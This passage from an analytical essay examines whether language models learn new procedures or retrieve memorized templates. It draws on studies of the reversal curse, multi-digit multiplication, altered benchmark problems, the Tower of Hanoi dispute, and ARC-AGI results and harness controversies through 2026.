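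A study of planetary orbits was less favourable to the optimists. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. All the orbits followed Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the model had found that law, a little further training should have enabled it to predict the forces, but its force predictions were poor. The formulas that best fitted those predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

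Training didn't reward the model for knowing about forces, and Kepler could predict a planet's next position without them. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where models tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. A model seems to learn as much about the process behind its data as it needs for its predictions. This supports premise 2 for abilities that improve prediction, but it also supports the Skeptic's doubt about whether a model that predicts well can discover deeper laws.

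### A test that could settle it

None of this evidence shows whether a large language model can build a new procedure or only retrieve and blend old ones. Researchers could investigate this by repeating Li's test with a language model. They would choose a procedure, such as a particular method of proof, and remove every example of it from a fully known training corpus, but keep the simpler steps from which a person could work it out. They would then train one model on the reduced corpus and another on the complete corpus for comparison.

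If the first model could still work out the procedure, nobody could say it had retrieved a template. If it failed where the second succeeded, that would strongly support Chollet's account. Running the test at several model sizes would also show whether the gap between the two models shrinks as loss falls. Removing the procedure completely would be difficult, since it may appear under another name or in a different field. Each new procedure would also need another expensive training run.

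## The reversal curse, multiplication and failures of composition

Until somebody runs such a test, much of the evidence about what language models have learned comes from their mistakes. Critics often point out that models couldn't reverse facts they knew, got long multiplications wrong, and made mistakes on altered versions of familiar problems. The best models now multiply very well, but there is less recent evidence about reversed facts and altered problems.

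### Facts that run one way

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it got 79% of them right. They then asked it for the child in each of the resulting 1,573 parent-child pairs. It succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries at each question.

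That test leaves some doubt, because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order these facts appeared in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained the model not to reveal information about private people. So Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 paraphrases of each fact, always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it could supply the description 50% of the time but never the name, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and training on other facts in both orders didn't help.

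Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A, perhaps by adding information about B to the model's internal representation of A. That step doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B, so its representation of B may not change. Similarly, a printed telephone directory lets you find the number for any name in seconds but is almost useless for finding the name for a number.

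When the prompt included the invented facts, every size of GPT-3 reversed them with 97% to 100% accuracy. The models failed when they had to recall a fact from training and the question reversed its order.

If the explanation is right, training a model to predict in both directions should help, and it does. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used each training text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but the names intact. Their models did far better on reversal tasks. The paper also explains why training on the whole internet isn't enough. Under Zipf's law most facts are rare, so many never appear in both orders. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored zero.

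However, these remedies may not give the model a single representation of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that the remedies work only if training explicitly makes the model predict the missing name. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

It is harder to tell whether the best current models still have the problem. A new chatbot naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son proves little, because the research made the example famous and the web now states the relationship in both directions. A reasoning model can also work around the problem by listing likely people and checking each one in the direction it knows. A convincing retest would require training a current model on newly invented facts and then making it answer immediately.

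People have trouble with reversal too. To work out which letter comes before Q, many people start around M and recite forwards, even though they understand alphabetical order. Psychologists have also found that people recall lists less well backwards than forwards, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. Someone who remembers that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can normally say who composed it.

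The reversal curse is therefore good evidence for Chollet's claim that models store many facts in something like a database. It reveals little about their reasoning, because the same models reversed facts well when the facts were in the prompt.

### Multiplication as a chain of steps

Multiplication is a better test of whether a model has learned a procedure. There are 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers, so a model that multiplies them reliably needs some general method.

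*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described such tasks as computation graphs. To work out 7 × 49, you multiply 7 by 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. Then you multiply 7 by 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write 34 in front of the 3 to get 343. Each intermediate result is a node in the graph, with arrows from the numbers it depends on. Larger numbers give wider and deeper graphs. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and its accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew.

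Lack of practice doesn't seem to fully explain why models fail at multiplication. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on written working. They spent a further $90,000 on prolonged training, hoping for grokking, in which small networks switch from memorizing answers to using a rule after a delay. Performance on larger problems did not improve.

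"Faith and Fate" concluded that the models were matching stored pieces of computation graphs, which is close to Chollet's idea of templates. When a model got a problem right, the partial computations it needed had appeared more often in its training data than when it got one wrong. This is only a correlation, and the common pieces may also have been the easy ones. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit problems, a size the model hadn't trained on. There, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake, so it apparently wasn't relying on its own working to get the answer.

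Dziri and colleagues also argued that errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it completes $n$ steps with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

We can check this against GPT-4 results in Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning steps. Given five worked examples and allowed to write out its steps, GPT-4 got 77% of four-digit by four-digit products right. Such a product involves 16 single-digit multiplications. Counting each as one step, together with its share of the adding and carrying, gives $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.77^{1/16}$, or about 1.6%. If that rate stayed constant, GPT-4 should have done much better on larger problems than it did:

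| Digits in each number | Single-digit multiplications | Expected at a constant 1.6% error | GPT-4 with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 77% (fitted) | 77% |
| 5 | 25 | 66% | 44% |
| 7 | 49 | 45% | 3% |
| 9 | 81 | 27% | 0% |

To match the results, the error rate per step would have to rise to about 3% for five digits and 7% for seven. Each step therefore became less reliable as the problem grew, so GPT-4 wasn't just following the rule and slipping at a constant rate. This would happen if it depended on familiar patterns, but it would also happen to a person who knew the method and kept losing their place on the page.

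Compounding error alone isn't evidence for or against memorization. Dziri and colleagues note that their proofs cover any estimator that makes occasional errors, and a clerk with a 1.6% error rate per step would also get most nine-digit products wrong. But the clerk can correct mistakes by checking the work, which the formula doesn't account for.

### Why ordinary training misses the method

Deng and colleagues showed that even GPT-2 Small, a very small model with 117 million parameters, can learn to multiply. Trained on problems and answers alone, it got 29% of four-digit products right and 1% of five-digit ones. They then trained it on problems with the working written out, and removed the working a few tokens at a time until none was left. After this "implicit chain-of-thought" training, it got 99% of nine-digit products right without writing any steps. GPT-4, a much larger model, had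 scored zero on nine-digit problems even when it wrote out the steps.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared networks trained in these two ways on multiplying four-digit numbers. A two-layer network with implicit chain-of-thought training reached 100% accuracy, while two-layer and 12-layer networks with ordinary training stayed below 1%.

To see where ordinary training goes wrong, number the digits of the two factors, $a$ and $b$, from the right, starting with 0. Digit $c_k$ of the answer comes from a running total, $\hat c_k$:

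$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, and the answer is 408. In longer problems the last digit still depends on only two digits, and the first digit is fairly easy to estimate. The digits in the middle depend on many products and on all the carries from their right. Ordinary training quickly learned the digits at the ends and then got stuck, with most of the middle digits never improving.

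The successful network had learned a method in which its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, where its second layer could retrieve them. It represented digits with sines and cosines, much as the network that learned modular addition did. To check their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues added one task to a network's ordinary training, predicting the running total at each digit. That network reached 99% accuracy without training on written working.

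Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to combine information from distant parts of the problem. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require this. Each step of the method children learn involves two digits and a carry, so the difficulty comes from how researchers lay out the problem. Under either explanation, a model should do much better if it can write intermediate results where it can find them again.

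These experiments partly support the critics, because networks trained in the ordinary way learned shortcuts for the first and last digits of the answer but not the rule. But the experiments also count against any claim that a neural network can't represent the rule. Chollet could reply that people supplied the method, either by writing out the working or by choosing the running total as a training target. The experiments don't show that a network would discover multiplication unaided.

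### How well models multiply now

In 2024 Deng reported that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, struggled beyond nine digits (AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024)). *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that GPT-5 got 97.8% of a set of multiplications right at its highest reasoning setting and 14.2% at its lowest. Most of its success therefore depended on written steps, which it followed far more reliably than GPT-4 had.

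*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten language models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and missed only sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers involves 400 single-digit multiplications. Getting all 20 such problems right suggests that uncorrected mistakes affect fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of those steps, compared with about 1 in 60 for GPT-4 on four-digit products.

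Commercial chatbots often use a calculator or write a program for large calculations. This gives the exact answer but shows only that the model can recognize when to use a tool. The models in Mohsenvand's comparison seem to have done the arithmetic themselves, because they made mistakes on long sums that a program would have got right. The difference matters little for dangerous uses of AI, because an attacker's model can use a calculator too.

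Mohsenvand's own system uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that solved only 23 of the 220 problems by itself. A conventional program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model supplies a digit, a carry or borrow, and the next operation. Only 2,446 such views are possible, so Mohsenvand trained the model on all of them and checked its output on every one. He proved that if the model is right on each view and the surrounding program is sound, the system is right for numbers of any length. The system solved all 220 problems.

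The model in this system has memorized 2,446 cases, yet the system can multiply numbers that nobody has multiplied before. People do much the same with a memorized times table and a routine for working on paper. So a store of fixed templates can support unlimited generalization if something combines them correctly. Mohsenvand's program does part of the combining by keeping the grid and moving the view. GPT-6.1 Sol apparently does all of it in its own written reasoning, at least for 20-digit numbers.

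### Familiar problems with something changed

A model might carry out a common procedure well because it has seen that procedure so often. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested this by changing an assumption behind a familiar task, such as by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. It also checked that the models understood the new assumption. GPT-4 and the other models tested did much worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance.

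People would do worse too. In base 7, 4 × 5 is written 26, meaning two sevens and six. Someone who is good at ordinary arithmetic knows the method for multiplying in base 7 but not the times table, so they would be slower and make more mistakes. With enough time and care, though, they could avoid most of the extra mistakes.

Some reasoning models fail at some multiplication problems even with many attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. They eventually solved every addition problem in base 10. Multiplication in base 7 was the hardest of the four conditions. There, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 failed all 32 attempts on 6% of the three-digit problems and 74% of the four-digit ones. This steep drop resembles GPT-4's collapse on ordinary multiplication. But this is a small model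 from early 2025, and the best current models may do far better.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, made smaller changes. It turned questions from GSM8K, the collection of school mathematics problems that Patel raised with Chollet, into templates and varied the names and numbers. Changing only the numbers lowered the models' accuracy. Adding an irrelevant remark, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, lowered it by up to 65%. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes, because they tend to assume that every number in a word problem is there for a reason. The models' mistake still shows that they had learned what school problems usually look like and relied on it too much.

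Misleading appearances still cause errors in some newer tests. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared arithmetic problems that need a long chain of carries with problems that only look as if they do. The three versions of the model it tested got 96.8% to 100% of the real chains right, but only 65.6% to 73.8% of the misleading ones. Someone following the rule column by column should find the real chains at least as hard as the misleading ones.

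### The argument over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 an Apple team that included several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The team found that reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on simple puzzles and better on medium ones, but both kinds failed on the hardest puzzles however much computing they used. The models even wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them.

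Critics of language models took this as proof that the models don't really reason. Within days, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had run out of room to answer. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens. If a model has to repeat its full list of moves at every step, even seven disks take about 80,000. A later re-examination, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same test had no solution, so failing them isn't evidence about a model's ability to reason.

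The reply about output limits is weaker than it first seemed. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found that no answer was cut off, so the models' failures there must have had some other cause.

Even so, a wrong list of 1,023 moves is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the method. The recursive solution fits in a few lines of code, and most people who know it would make a mistake somewhere if they had to write out every move. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) separates the length of the solution from other sources of difficulty, such as how many moves are available at each step. A checkers puzzle from the same test takes only 120 moves at size ten, so "complexity" means different things in different puzzles. Progress in coding agents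 also counts against the claim that models must fail on long chains of steps. These agents now complete tasks that take people hours, partly because they can run their work, notice mistakes and try again.

### Telling retrieval from slips

The pattern of a model's errors can show whether it lacked the method or slipped while using it, which a wrong answer alone doesn't show. If a model retrieves stored answers, it should do best on the problems that appear most often in its training data. If it carries out a rule, it should do worst on problems with many difficult steps, however common they are, and its wrong answers should look like slips in the procedure.

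*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes in this way and found both patterns. Small models were clearly better at multiplications that appear in a sample of web text. In larger models, carries mattered more, and more of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of ten, as happens after a single slip in long multiplication. This is some of the best evidence for premise 2 in the debate over arithmetic, because it suggests that scale moved these models from remembering answers towards working them out.

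*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested small models on multiplication when they had to answer immediately. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model seems to estimate the size of the answer and track parity separately, rather than look up the answer or do long multiplication. Similar-sized Llama and Gemma models didn't show the parity pattern, so models that fail at the same task may fail for different reasons.

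More time should also help to separate the two explanations, since a model that has learned the method could use it to catch mistakes. A fair test would be to describe an unfamiliar procedure in the prompt and give a leading model no time limit, but no calculator or code either. If the model succeeded on short problems but collapsed on longer ones, while handling equally long problems with a familiar procedure, that would be strong evidence for Chollet's view. The small DeepSeek model's base-7 results may show such a collapse. Running the same problems on the frontier models that now multiply 20-digit numbers would show whether they fail in the same way.

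## ARC-AGI as a test of learning new skills

Multiplication in base 7 closely resembles ordinary multiplication. Chollet wanted a test made of tasks that nobody had practised in any form, and in 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. Language models did badly on it for five years, then improved very quickly on the original and on two harder versions. These results are some of the best evidence on whether language models can learn something new, but people disagree about how to interpret them.

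### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet introduced the test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also states his distinction between skill and intelligence precisely. He proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) summarizes his complaint that a developer can "buy" skill with enough data and computing power.

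*ARCLE* (2024), a paper about training AI systems on ARC, reproduces his formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level the learner must reach and $\omega_T$ is how much the task counts. $C$ is one possible course of training, with probability $p_C$. The fraction is the important part. In it, $GD$, the generalization difficulty, measures how far the task goes beyond what the training showed, $P$ is the learner's relevant prior knowledge and $E$ is its experience. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, and each starts with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, the first scores 50 times higher.

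Nobody can calculate this fraction for a real system, because Chollet defined its quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would do certain jobs, and no general procedure can find those lengths. ARC is a practical substitute. It limits experience by giving only a few examples of each task, and it limits prior knowledge to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist or that a closed outline has an inside. Chollet added that comparing two systems is meaningful only if their priors are similar. A person and a model trained on much of the internet don't obviously meet that condition.

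An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids with coloured cells. In one of the public practice puzzles, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second is identical, except that any black cells enclosed by the green lines are yellow. The solver has to notice that green cells touching only at their corners can still enclose an area. The solver then gets a new grid and must colour every cell correctly. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to earlier puzzles shouldn't help.

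### From program search to reasoning models

Early on, other programs solved ARC puzzles better than language models did. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. This history comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet and Knoop set up to run the test. Pretrained models used on their own scored close to zero for years, and those of early 2026 still did poorly.

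Test-time training made the first big difference, in 2024. A developer takes the few example pairs in one puzzle, makes many variants by rotating the grids or swapping the colours, and briefly trains the model on them before it answers. The changed weights are used only for that puzzle. This method scored 53.5% on the private set. It fit Chollet's view that a model must adapt to a new problem instead of retrieving an old solution. It is also a crude, temporary form of learning on the job.

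OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% at a much higher cost. ARC Prize (2025) later described the first version of ARC-AGI as the only benchmark that showed exactly when AI "moved beyond pure memorization".

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first version. Language models again scored near zero. eWeek gives launch scores of 0% for Claude 3.7 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and o3 later scored 3%. OpenAI never released the version of o3 that scored 75.7% on the December test, so the two o3 scores come from different versions of the model. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a sceptic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends the ARC leaderboards as a better measure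 of progress towards AGI than any other benchmark.

Progress by that measure was rapid. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, at $30 per puzzle. The best entry in that year's prize competition, which strictly limited computing power, scored 24% using a 4-billion-parameter model, artificial practice puzzles and test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identified the year's theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system writes a program for one puzzle and keeps improving it. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

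*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Accuracy scores alone don't show this difference, which is a serious gap in a test of efficiency. The third version of ARC-AGI is meant to include efficiency in the score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

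The first level of each ARC-AGI-3 game works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. In one game, the player has to discover that movement is mirrored. Claude Opus 4.7 worked this out on the first level but made up a rule about "drilling" on the second (BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3*).

The designers tried to prevent shortcuts. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, random play could beat some games in an early preview, so the designers tested the final set with random players for up to a million steps. They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too alike if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as separate programs for both.

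To score a level, the foundation compares the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with the number a typical successful person needed, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If people need 20 actions to finish a level, an AI that also needs 20 scores 100%. One that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. The foundation stops the AI at five times the number of actions people need. Using fewer actions than people earns a small bonus on that level, capped so that one lucky shortcut can't distort the result. Time spent thinking doesn't count.

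Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last a third. A model that finishes only the first level, using four times as many actions as people, gets a sixteenth of a fifteenth, or about 0.4%. The launch scores were about that size. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported Gemini 3.1 Pro in first place with 0.37%. In April the foundation revised its table and put Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%.

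The human score of 100% in the publicity means that people can solve every game, but most individuals would not score 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but a low figure is likely under the scoring rule, which compares everyone with a typical person among those who finished the level.

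### Two scores for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on the private games, and Opus 5 raised the record to 30.16% on 24 July 2026. Five days later, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected to how the foundation had tested its model.

The dispute was about the harness, the software that passes moves between the model and the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI repeated the test on the public games with two settings from its own products, one that retained the reasoning and one that summarized old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,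 and the model produced a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize answered that using the same set-up for every company's model keeps the comparison fair (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). That is true, but discarding a model's plan after each move is an odd way to test learning.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. The table gives the scores on the private games and the total cost of each run, to the nearest hundred dollars, at different settings for how much the model reasons.

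| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning helps a great deal and lowers the cost, because the model finishes in fewer moves. With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That score is surprising if retained reasoning explains the whole gain, because the model should have had little reasoning to retain. Keeping a usable record of the game may matter more than OpenAI's explanation suggests.

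Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same mistake, points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. It gives the fair comparison as 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

OpenAI also changed several figures in its launch announcement after publishing it, including Astra's rate of false statements and a rival's mathematics score. Two Stanford researchers called this "benchmaxxing", meaning that a company reruns tests under different conditions until the numbers improve. The ARC score changed too, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% in the published announcement. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's table, for maximum and high effort respectively, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the better of two nearly equal runs. ARC Prize kept its results but changed its policy. It had planned to publish official scores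 without any special harness, and it now reports labelled scores with and without one.

The comparison with people is more impressive than either percentage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the median person on nearly every level and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. Because of the cap, the score can't reflect an advantage of that size.

Astra's notes suggest how it did this. In one game, it wrote a line of shorthand recording the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several moving parts, and it matched each operation to an exact control. Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. So models from at least two companies now write down explicit rules for games they have just encountered, and it is hard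 to describe that as retrieving a stored answer.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's supporters can reply that the models had practised. The foundation itself believes this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent and solve puzzles in the same style, check the answers by computer, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this millions of times could cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that any new puzzle would closely resemble one used in training.

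The foundation's main evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain the numbers, but Gemini used the right colours in its reasoning. It must have seen ARC material in training, but that doesn't show how much it had practised. ARC had been public for six years, so a model could have picked up the colour code from discussions on the web.

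*PotARCin* (2026) raises a related doubt about the first version of ARC-AGI. It assumes that a solver that has really learned a rule should be able to use it in closely related tasks, not just fill in the one grid the puzzle requires.

Practice is harder to arrange for ARC-AGI-3. The foundation published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the private ones different and more difficult. But a company could build thousands of small puzzle games of its own without seeing a private one, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to find out. Astra's uneven results elsewhere give some reason for suspicion. On the general index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis used at the time, it scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A large improvement in the ability to learn anything new should have shown up there too, unless the index rewarded mainly things that both models already knew. (Artificial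 Analysis brought in a harder version the next day.)

First-day scores also support the sceptics. Leading models that had been doing well on one version scored near zero when the next came out. If they had gained a general ability to master new puzzles, a change of format shouldn't have hurt them so much. But models did recover faster each time. They took five years to score above 75% on the first version and 16 months to reach 90% on the second. On the third, Astra reached 62.7% in less than six months, or nearly 100% with its memory intact. Companies were also trying much harder by then, so the shorter times don't measure the models' ability alone.

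Even if OpenAI did use practice games, it isn't clear how much that should count against Astra. The people in the testing centre had probably played video games, and they too had learned to try each key and watch what moves. The important thing is how much practice a learner needs. Unlike Chollet's formula, the third version counts only the actions taken during the game and ignores everything the model learned beforehand.

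### Credit to the harness

Another reply is that high scores come from the software around the model, called a harness, and there is good evidence that this is sometimes true. When researchers built a harness with a few public games in mind, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In that case, people had worked out a useful strategy and built it into the harness. According to ARC Prize, its first milestone prize in 2026 went to a small open model whose harness turns each game into a programming exercise.

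The Provider Adapter adds no strategy for these games. It gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, as human players have always had to theirs. Live Science calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rivals, but TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both descriptions are partly right, because the features are OpenAI's and are for OpenAI's models.

Memory alone also can't explain Astra's score. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier than the private ones. The new model must account for much of the difference.

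However, TNW reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly the same result with another harness, though Strands Agents was scoring its own product. The foundation keeps the private games for its own tests and competition, and warns that self-reported scores aren't evidence of progress towards AGI. If these results carried over to the private games, they would suggest that Opus 5 learns much better than its official score implies, and that OpenAI's lead is small.

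The combined system matters more for judging danger, because anyone who uses a model for an attack or for research will give it a memory. The Standard score is more useful for tracking how much the models themselves have improved.

### Small, closed worlds

ARC Prize itself has a reservation about the games. They are deterministic, so the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. People can finish most of them within minutes. A player who makes a mistake can usually undo it or start again, and nobody in the game lies or changes the rules. After a few dozen moves, a player can have a complete and exact model of the game, which no one has ever had of a company or a hospital.

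This limits the result more than the other two replies do. Astra learned the rules of small worlds that fit into its notes, and the test can't show how it would cope when evidence is unreliable or success is hard to recognize. The games don't test lasting learning either. A player needs to remember the first level when playing the sixth, but doesn't have to remember anything from one game to the next, so Karpathy and Patel's complaint about forgetting still applies.

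People were still far cheaper than AI at these games. A run costing $18,800 over 55 private games comes to about $340 per game. People in the foundation's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or one every ten minutes, which would cost about $5 per game at $30 an hour. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions rather than money, which suits settings where mistakes have serious consequences.

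### Chollet's standard and the claim of AGI

In 2024 Chollet wanted to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks that were truly new to it. With the adapter, Astra adapted in almost all of 55 games, usually in fewer moves than people needed, and this is as clear as adaptation within a game could reasonably be expected to be. But how new the games were to Astra depends on OpenAI's training data, and Chollet never said how many cases he would need or how varied they should be. The results come close to meeting his standard for small puzzle worlds, but they don't settle whether Astra would meet it in anything larger.

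They are harder to reconcile with what the foundation wrote in April. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate only fields where the base model has enough knowledge and a computer can check the answers exactly. Otherwise, it says, they "remain bound to task-specific training". The games require almost no knowledge, and a player learns whether it was right only by finishing a level. Astra is a counterexample unless OpenAI trained it heavily on similar games. Such training would fit the foundation's account, since a computer can easily tell when someone has won a game.

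OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the model's launch that people might look back on it as the moment AGI arrived. The foundation wouldn't go that far, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that beating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI, so it did not invent that condition after seeing the result. Five leading AI laboratories sponsored work on ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation isn't entirely independent, though ARC Prize says an academic panel audits its testing. Its refusal to call the model AGI is more convincing because it goes against the interest of a company it was praising.

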